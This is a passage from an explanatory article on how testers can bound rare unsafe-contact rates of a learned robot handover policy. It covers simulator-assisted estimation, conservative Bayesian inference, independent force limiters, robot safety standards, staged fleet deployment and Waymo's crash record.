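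The extra simulated objects also came from a public repository rather than the collection used in the laboratory. With four starting positions, π0's simulated score averaged 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the extra ones. If the extra objects are harder, that difference of five percentage points becomes an error in the estimate that the paired trials can't correct. An error of that size matters little for a success rate near 80%, but it is 500 times the handover target.

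### Adjusting how much the simulator counts

A related method, control variates, multiplies each simulated outcome by a factor β before using it in the formula. When β is 1, the result is the estimate above, and when β is 0, it is the plain average of the real trials. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the best β and show that it gives a variance of

(Var(y)/n) · (1 − ρ² · N/(N + n)),

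where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes. With the best β, adding simulated trials can never make the estimate less precise.

The number of real trials saved depends almost entirely on ρ, the correlation between real and simulated results. Luo and colleagues measured how close a self-driving car came to other vehicles at intersections, then replayed the recorded scenes in a simulator. The correlation was 0.995, and 138 paired trials with 781 extra simulated ones were as informative as 807 real trials. For a four-legged robot following speed commands, the correlation was only 0.07, and the variance fell by 0.3%.

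They then trained a small network to predict the four-legged robot's real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, which made 145 pairs as good as 200 real trials. But training the network took another 50 pairs, so the net saving was about five real trials.

Training the predictor on other data avoids this problem. In *X4Val*, Luo and colleagues train it on simulations, older policy versions or other robots, without paired trials. For a block-stacking arm, it learned to predict success from a photograph of the starting scene. That experiment used 100 real runs, 5,000 simulated runs of a different policy, and 200 photographs of real scenes in which the robot never moved. In simulated driving, data from five older policy versions lowered the variance for the newest version by 38.4%, so 200 evaluations gave about the same precision as 325 would have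 without the predictor. After retraining a handover policy, testers could use its old trials in the same way. These trials would improve the predictor, but they would not count as trials of the new policy.

The methods in both papers give weaker guarantees than SureSim when there are few trials. Testers have to estimate the best β and the true variance from the data, and the intervals can be too narrow if those estimates are off. Badithela and colleagues tried the control-variates method on artificial data with a known average. As the number of simulated trials grew, its intervals began to miss that average more often than they should, in the same cases where they were narrower than SureSim's. SureSim builds its intervals with a betting method, so its error level holds for any number of trials.

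The problem is much worse for rare events. If all 300 real handovers are clean, every yᵢ is zero and so is the estimated correlation. The best β and the estimated variance are then also zero, and the interval runs from zero to zero, which would imply that the robot can never strike anyone. Luo and colleagues don't claim that their method covers this case, and they note that full validation has to measure rare, severe outcomes separately.

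*Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) combines control variates with importance sampling by subtracting a prediction from each weighted result. This makes the estimate more precise when dangerous conditions produce failures, but a test with no failures still needs a separate upper bound.

### Assuming a limit on the simulator's error

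Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, compute upper bounds on a robot's failure probability from simulated trials alone. They first assume that the simulator is exact and apply Clopper and Pearson's bound to the simulated failures. They then assume instead that the real failure probability exceeds the simulated one by at most a gap g, and add g to the simulated bound.

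A million simulated handovers without a failure give a simulated bound of 3 in a million, so the robot meets the handover target if g, the gap between the simulated and real failure probabilities, is at most 0.97 in 10,000. That value is difficult to justify because the gap depends on the real failure probability, which the testers are trying to bound. Vincent and colleagues concede that choosing the gap "may be challenging". They checked their bounds by changing the starting conditions of a simulated four-legged robot, and the bounds held as guaranteed whenever the change stayed within the assumed gap. This confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how to choose g for a physical arm.

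They also warn against testing several policies and reporting the lowest bound, which raises the error level just as repeating a failed test does. With ten policies, computing each bound at an error level of about 0.5% corrects for this, but it takes about 76% more clean trials. In simulation, the extra trials require only computing time.

### Why rare failures still need as many real trials

Testers can replace the assumed gap with something they can measure. Each real failure either has a simulated partner that also fails or one that doesn't. If p_sim is the failure probability in the simulator and u is the chance that only the real robot fails, then

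p ≤ p_sim + u.

If none of n paired trials contains a failure that the simulator missed, u is at most about 3/n. With 300 pairs, that limit is 0.99%, so the bound on p stays above 0.99% even after a billion simulated handovers without a failure. Lowering the limit on u to 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 pairs. If the real trials in those pairs contain no failures, they verify the target without a simulator.

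The same inequality can give a tighter bound when failures are common. Suppose the robot makes hard contact in 10 of 300 paired trials, the simulator predicts all ten, and the simulated failure rate over millions of trials is 3.3%. The upper bound is then about 4.3%, compared with 5.6% from the real trials alone.

When failures are as rare as the target, even an excellent simulator's outcomes correlate only weakly with real ones. Suppose a simulator predicts 90% of hard contacts and gives false alarms in only 1% of clean handovers, which is far better than the world models in the previous section. If the robot exactly meets the target, the correlation between simulated and real outcomes is about 0.09, and control variates would reduce the variance by only 0.8%. Without the factor β, the variance of the differences would be about 100 times that of the real outcomes, because false alarms would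 outnumber hard contacts by 100 to 1.

### If the simulator predicts a known share of failures

There is one way to need fewer real trials. Let s be the share of real failures that the simulator also predicts. The simulated failures include at least these, so p_sim is at least s × p, and therefore

p ≤ p_sim / s.

Real trials now have to establish s instead of p, which requires observing real failures rather than clean trials. If the simulator predicted only 90% of failures, it would predict 29 in a row less than 5% of the time. So 29 real failures, all predicted, show that s is at least 90%. Showing a smaller s takes fewer real failures but more simulated trials, as the table shows for the handover target. Each column of counts uses a 5% error level.

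| Share of failures predicted, s | Real failures needed, all predicted | Highest simulated failure rate allowed | Clean simulated handovers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 0.9 in 10,000 | 33,285 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.5 in 10,000 | 59,914 |
| 10% | 2 | 0.1 in 10,000 | 299,572 |

Because the claim relies on both counts, its total error level can reach 10%. To keep the total at 5% in the first row, the testers need 30 real failures and about 54,200 simulated handovers.

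In the last row, two real failures and a few days of computing would replace 29,956 real trials, but only if the simulator ran 299,572 handovers without a false alarm. This is because p_sim includes false alarms. For example, a simulator that predicts failure every time has an s of 100%, but its bound on p is also 100%. The main repaired world model in the previous section gave false alarms in 38% of successful runs.

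Testers can correct for the simulator's false alarms by running real trials in the situations it marks as dangerous. Suppose it marks 0.5% of handovers, and the testers run 165 of these on the real robot without a hard contact. Then at most 1.8% of the marked handovers lead to a hard contact, or 0.9 in 10,000 of all handovers. If the marked handovers include at least 90% of the hard contacts, the overall rate is at most 1 in 10,000.

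Unlike importance sampling, this gives testers a measured reason to trust the conditions they leave out. At a total error level of 5%, this requires 36 real failures, all in marked situations, and 198 clean trials drawn from the marked handovers in their usual proportions. If every attempt to cause a failure worked, the total would be 234 real runs, within the budget of 300. Whether the resulting claim is sound depends on where the 36 failures come from.

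### Can testers provoke the failures they need?

A robot that exactly meets the target would need about 290,000 handovers to produce 29 hard contacts, nearly ten times as many as the direct test, so waiting for failures to happen is impractical. The testers would have to cause them, for example by freezing the camera image or snatching the object with a padded dummy hand.

Provoked failures are valid evidence about s only if the simulator is no better at predicting them than at predicting the failures that happen in use. Suppose it predicts every hard contact caused by a frozen image and none caused by a caught sleeve. Testers who freeze the image 29 times will conclude that s is at least 90%, but if sleeves cause half of the hard contacts in use, s is at most 50%. The 29 trials are also clustered because they repeat one kind of failure, so they are closer to one independent observation than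 to 29.

The testers also have to find the failures independently of the simulator's predictions, for instance by asking people who have never seen the simulated results to choose the conditions. If they search in the simulator and then reproduce what they find on the real arm, the simulator will have predicted every failure they collect. They would get 29 out of 29 even if the simulator missed nine tenths of the failures that occur in use.

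On Parashar and colleagues' block-pushing arm, the model trained only on simulated data predicted one of nine real failures. The share of real failures it predicts, s, could therefore be as low as 0.6%, and the real failure rate could be up to about 175 times the simulated one. The model retrained on physical trials predicted eight of the nine, so the real rate could be at most about 1.75 times the predicted one. These failures were common, and a model may well do worse on rare ones.

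Altering recorded movements, as Xu and colleagues did, makes it easy to produce many varied failures. In use, however, a hard contact usually happens because the policy has output a bad movement. Replaying that movement tests whether the simulator predicts the contact, but not whether it produces the sensor readings, such as glare on a wet mug, that would lead the policy to output the movement.

Some failures will also be of kinds that the testers did not think to provoke. If these occur at a rate v, the bound becomes p_sim/s + v, where s now refers only to the kinds that the testers tried. A run of n ordinary trials without a failure can limit v only to about 3/n, so for 300 trials the bound is again about 1%. Provoking failures therefore removes the need for 29,956 trials only if the testers have other reasons to believe they have covered nearly every kind of failure. A robot that strikes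 people at random, with no cause that a simulator could represent, would easily pass such a test.

### Where simulated trials do save real ones

Simulated trials are most useful for estimating quantities that vary in every trial. Suppose testers want the average peak force in a handover, and simulated forces have a correlation of 0.9 with real ones. With enough additional simulations, 300 real trials paired with simulated ones would estimate that average as precisely as about 1,580 real trials alone. Engineers could use this method to check whether a new gripper is gentler on average, or to compare several policies without running thousands of handovers with each.

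Simulated results can also guide real testing without counting as evidence. Chen and Weng use them to set the stakes in a betting test. Testers can also use them in importance sampling to choose the conditions for real trials.

The simplest use of simulated trials is to look for failures. If a simulated customer reaches early and the arm hits their wrist, the testers can stage the same handover with a dummy hand, and a false alarm uses up only a few real trials. But if nothing goes wrong in a simulated handover, confirming that the real arm is just as safe there would take many real repetitions.

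## What supports a claim when the rate is too low to test?

An operator who can't run 29,956 handovers before launch can still use what engineers already know about the robot, add a safeguard that works when the policy fails, or collect the missing evidence in service. Each option depends on an assumption that 300 clean trials can't test.

### Starting from a partial belief

The Bayesian calculations by Littlewood and Strigini started from a full prior, which states how plausible every failure rate is. Few engineers can honestly supply one. They may be 90% sure that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000 without knowing how to spread the other 10% over the worse rates. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only that one statement instead of a full prior. Bishop, Strigini, Povyakalo, Zhao and others developed it for systems such as nuclear protection software. The method considers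 every prior consistent with the statement and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove which assumption that is. Let θ be the belief that the failure probability is at most ε, and let p₀ be the target. If no trial fails, the least favourable case puts the whole of θ exactly at ε and everything else just above p₀, where a bad robot is hardest to tell from a good one. After n clean trials, the belief that the robot meets the target is then at least

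θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p₀)^n].

The table applies this to the handover target of 1 in 10,000.

| Belief before testing that p is at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean handovers needed for a 95% belief that p is at most 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 94.87% | 300 |

The method takes more trials than the 29,956 that the zero-failure rule requires if the starting belief is below about 56%. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for Kalra and Paddock's cars, which needed 275 million miles without a death. Someone who is 90% sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, and someone who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

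As in Littlewood and Strigini's example, the final confidence depends almost entirely on the starting belief, because the 300 available trials raise confidence only from 94.87% to 95%.

A single hard contact sharply increases the number of handovers needed. The least favourable assumption is now that the good robots have the lowest possible failure rate, because a failure is least likely from them. If that rate is assumed to be 1 in a million, the engineer who was 90% sure needs about 54,100 handovers instead of 8,300. The classical test with one failure allowed takes about 47,400.

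To justify being 90% sure, Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at similar systems that went through similar verification, and finding what share of them proved free of dangerous faults in long service. They also suggest using evidence from verification of the simpler safety subsystems, and from simulated operation to the extent that engineers can trust it. Learned handover policies have almost no such history. Showing that one earlier policy met the limit of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean handovers, and a track record would have to contain many such policies. The 300 clean trials can't justify that 90% belief either if the testers also want to use them as the test.

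The remaining support comes from the parts of the robot that don't learn, such as a mechanical stop or a force-limiting circuit. Engineers can inspect these parts and have built thousands like them. If such a part would prevent nearly every hard contact whatever the policy does, a high starting belief in the claim is at least arguable.

### A safeguard that doesn't depend on the policy

Suppose the arm has a force limiter, a separate circuit that stops the motors before contact force reaches the limit, and the limiter fails 1% of the times it is needed. As with the force monitor, multiplying this by the policy's 1% bound from 300 clean trials gives the handover target only if the limiter and the policy fail independently. The testers also have to count every trial in which the limiter stopped the motors as a policy failure. Otherwise the limiter may have produced the clean record, and the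 calculation would count its effect twice.

Very little dependence is enough to spoil the result. If the policy fails with probability a, the limiter with probability b, and ρ is the correlation between the two failures, then both fail with probability

ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)·b(1 − b)).

If a and b are both 1%, a correlation of 0.01 doubles the rate of hard contacts to 2 in 10,000, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 11 in 10,000.

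Failures of the policy and the limiter are correlated when they have a common cause. Both may read the same force sensor, or share a power supply that sags when the arm lifts something heavy. The problem is worse when the safeguard is itself a learned program. Agia develops monitors that check a running policy for inconsistent behaviour and stalled progress on the task. They don't need examples of failures to learn from, which makes them attractive for rare events. But if a monitor uses the same camera image as the policy, glare on a wet mug may cause both to fail.

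Engineers look for common causes mainly by tracing what the two systems share and then breaking it. They cut the shared supply or freeze the sensor, and check that the limiter still stops the arm. ISO 13849-1, the main standard for safety-related parts of machine controls, includes a checklist for safeguards built from two channels. Designs earn points for measures such as separate wiring and different technologies, and need at least 65 out of 100. The score is an organised judgement rather than a measured correlation between the channels' failures.

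Testers can also provoke dangerous movements and count how often the limiter stops them. But the provoked movements must have the same causes as those that occur when the robot is in use, which is as hard to ensure as when testers provoke failures to check a simulator.

Logs from service could help, but a working limiter prevents the failures they would otherwise record. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that the car had to brake. Analysts have to use the data recorded before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and the result depends on their model. Salako and Muhammad also show that logs which record failures without their type, such as a needless stop or a missed danger, can lead to dangerously optimistic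 claims even when analysts try to be cautious.

### The failure rates that standards require

ISO 13849-1 sorts safety functions into performance levels, from a to e, by how often they may fail dangerously. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, used to require level d with a two-channel design for all safety functions. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 edition mostly replaces this with a default level for each function, which designers can depart from after a more thorough risk assessment.

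| Safety function in ISO 10218:2025 | Usual level | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Mean running time per failure at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls of very weak robots (class 1) | b | 10 in a million | 11 years |
| Emergency stop | c | 3 in a million | 38 years |
| Protective stop, speed limit of 250 mm/s | d | 1 in a million | 114 years |

KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* describes an alternative route with a stricter limit, fewer than 0.443 dangerous failures per million hours. ELE Times describes single-channel hardware that meets this limit. Its parts run for an average of 62 years before a dangerous failure, and built-in diagnostics catch 90% of those failures.

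Engineers calculate a limiter's failure rate from the failure records of its components, rather than by testing one limiter for 114 years. This works because the components exist in large numbers and wear out in known ways. A learned policy has no such components, and its faults are in the design, so every copy has them from the first day.

For hardware faults, then, 1% per occasion is easy to meet. If a limiter that barely reaches level d were inspected every 2,000 working hours, and faults stayed hidden between inspections, it would be out of order about 0.1% of the time on average. The more likely problem is that the limiter works as designed but doesn't prevent the harm. A stop circuit may react only after a fast arm has hit the wrist. Scissors can cut at a force well below the limit, which is why ISO 10218 sets pressure limits for sharp contact as well as force limits. The required failure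 rates don't cover either case.

The handover robot may not fall under the standard. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of ISO 10218, excludes service robots in places open to the public and consumer products for the home. It therefore covers an arm that hands tools to factory workers but not the same arm at a shop counter. The shop arm's maker can still copy the limiter requirements, but can't cite compliance with the standard as a shortcut to legal conformity.

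European law addresses learned behaviour more directly. The EU Machinery Regulation becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023). The summary in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of product that an outside body must assess. One category is safety components that use machine learning to ensure a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Control systems with such behaviour must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. The Regulation sets no maximum failure rate for learned behaviour.

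The law doesn't settle whether a policy that stopped learning before sale is "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a certification company, reads the term broadly because it considers a trained model just as unpredictable whether or not it keeps learning. On that reading, a learned monitor that serves as the robot's safeguard would need outside assessment, but a conventional limiter would not. This gives manufacturers a legal reason, besides the statistical one, to avoid using learned components in the final safeguard.

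### Letting the fleet grow with the evidence

Robots in service collect evidence far faster than a laboratory does. A hundred robots each making 200 handovers a day would reach 29,956 handovers in a day and a half. But after 300 clean trials the failure probability could still be 1%, and at that rate the fleet would cause about 200 hard contacts a day.

The operator can limit the damage by adding robots only as fast as the upper bound falls. A single robot at 1% would cause two hard contacts a day. If the operator never lets the expected daily number, calculated at the current bound, go much above two, the number of robots is the number of clean handovers so far divided by 300.

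| Day | Clean handovers so far | Upper bound on p | Robots that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1% | 1 |
| 5 | 1,700 | 0.18% | 5 |
| 8 | 7,500 | 0.04% | 25 |
| 10 | 20,700 | 0.014% | 69 |

If nothing goes wrong, the total passes 29,956 during the tenth day. Waiting the extra eight and a half days cuts the worst expected toll of the first day from 200 people to two. Checking the total every evening carries no statistical penalty, as with any test that allows no failures. A robot with a true failure rate of one in 100 handovers has an 87% chance of failing at least once on the first day.

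This assumes that the operator hears about a hard contact quickly and stops every robot. On the tenth day the fleet makes 13,800 handovers. If a customer reports a broken finger a week late, the operator will already have expanded the fleet based on a record that wrongly showed no hard contacts.

Salako and Muhammad describe a more formal version by Bishop and colleagues called confidence bootstrapping. It uses conservative Bayesian inference to find a lower limit on the chance that the next stretch of operation will be failure-free, and makes each stage of deployment depend on that limit. An engineer who was 90% sure that the handover robot fails at most once in 100,000 times could, after 300 failure-free trials, claim at least a 97% chance that the next 300 will also be failure-free. That claim is much easier to support than one about the robot's whole working life, and it may be enough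 for the operator to decide about next week's operation.

Early evidence also has to carry over to later sites. The first shop will probably have patient customers and good lighting. Zhao and colleagues work out how much new testing a move requires, using only the belief that the new site is no more dangerous than the old one. Suppose the robot has made 8,300 clean handovers in the first shop, which was enough for the engineer who started at 90%. If the engineer is 99% sure that the second shop is no more dangerous, their formula requires about 2,400 more clean handovers there. If the engineer is only 80% sure, it requires about 21,900, more than the first shop needed, because the good record could itself mean that the first shop was unusually easy. The same formula covers a software update, with the new version in place of the second shop.

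### The record of driverless taxis

Waymo has the largest public record of a learned system working among people without a human driver. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) gives a total of 127 million miles for September 2025, and by June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million. Waymo publishes the following crash rates for that distance, regardless of who was at fault.

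| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The human figures come from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties, limited to passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo drives on, excluding freeways. Waymo then weights them towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

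The first row amounts to three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Even with so few crashes, the upper bound at the 5% error level is about 0.03 per million miles, a seventh of the human rate. The estimate has also held up as the distance grew. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* cites a peer-reviewed study that found 85% fewer serious injuries over 56.7 million miles, and Waymo reported 92% fewer serious-injury crashes at 170 million.

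In March 2026, Hawkins reported that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. US law requires operators to file the crash reports, and outsiders can download them, but Waymo chose the benchmark and did the analysis. Waymo also corrected the human rate for unreported injuries. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The average human driver is a low standard because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo cites an insurance study that Swiss Re carried out with it, which compared its taxis with cars from model years 2018 to 2021 and found 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles.

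Other gaps are harder to close. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, and its cities get little snow. It also pools all software releases, so the record reflects an average of past versions rather than the current one. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

A clean record in a new place can be weak evidence of safety. Waymo's taxis had no serious crashes in their first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.2 over that distance, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). A driver no safer than a human would therefore have a 30% chance of having none. Waymo does have statistically significant results in Atlanta for crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, because those are more common.

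Nothing comparable seems to be public for humanoid or household robots. Even if a maker published every injury and every hour of use, there would be no human benchmark to compare them with. Police record crashes, but nobody records how often people injure someone during tasks such as handing over scissors.

Waymo says it judges each release before launch through a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable) and uses crash data afterwards to check that judgement. A robot maker who wants to follow the taxis' example therefore still has to justify its launch beforehand.

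### Who bears the risk in the meantime

A robot that exactly meets the handover target averages three hard contacts in 29,956 handovers. Staged deployment still requires that many handovers, but it moves most of them from paid volunteers, who agreed to be in a test, to customers who may not know they are in one. Stopping at the first hard contact limits the harm to about one person, if the operator finds out in time.

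The main argument for deploying a robot before its rate of unsafe behaviour can be tested is that waiting also hurts people. Waymo cites a RAND modelling study which found that deploying cars slightly safer than human drivers now could prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones. The argument is strong when the machine replaces something dangerous, such as human driving, but weak for a robot at a shop counter, because the human assistant it replaces hardly ever injures customers. It would be stronger for a robot arm that spares nurses or warehouse staff from heavy lifting, though that would require evidence of how many injuries the arm prevents.

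Even where early deployment reduces total harm, the people who are hurt may not be the ones who benefit. Pedestrians, unlike Waymo's passengers, don't choose to share the street with the car. Waymo's figures suggest that pedestrians have still benefited, with 7 crashes that injured them against an expected 93. The operator of a handover robot has no such figures at the start, and keeps the saved wages whether or not the robot turns out to be safe.

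Workers have even less choice than customers, since they may lose their jobs if they refuse to stand next to the robot. How European law should protect them is currently in dispute. A 2026 amendment stopped most of the AI Act's high-risk rules from applying directly to machinery, as the law firm Cooley explains, and the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, these should apply by 2 August 2028. Supporters of the change wanted to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. An article in Social Europe objects that workers can be seriously injured or killed when a learned safety function fails, and that strict requirements for such functions are therefore necessary.

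An operator can make a trial fairer to the people involved by telling them that the robot is on trial, offering a human assistant instead, and insuring anyone the robot might hurt. It can also start with soft, light objects, or with its own staff if they are genuinely free to refuse. Starting this way makes the early handovers safer partly by making them easier, so a record without incidents is weaker evidence that the robot can safely hand scissors to a distracted customer.
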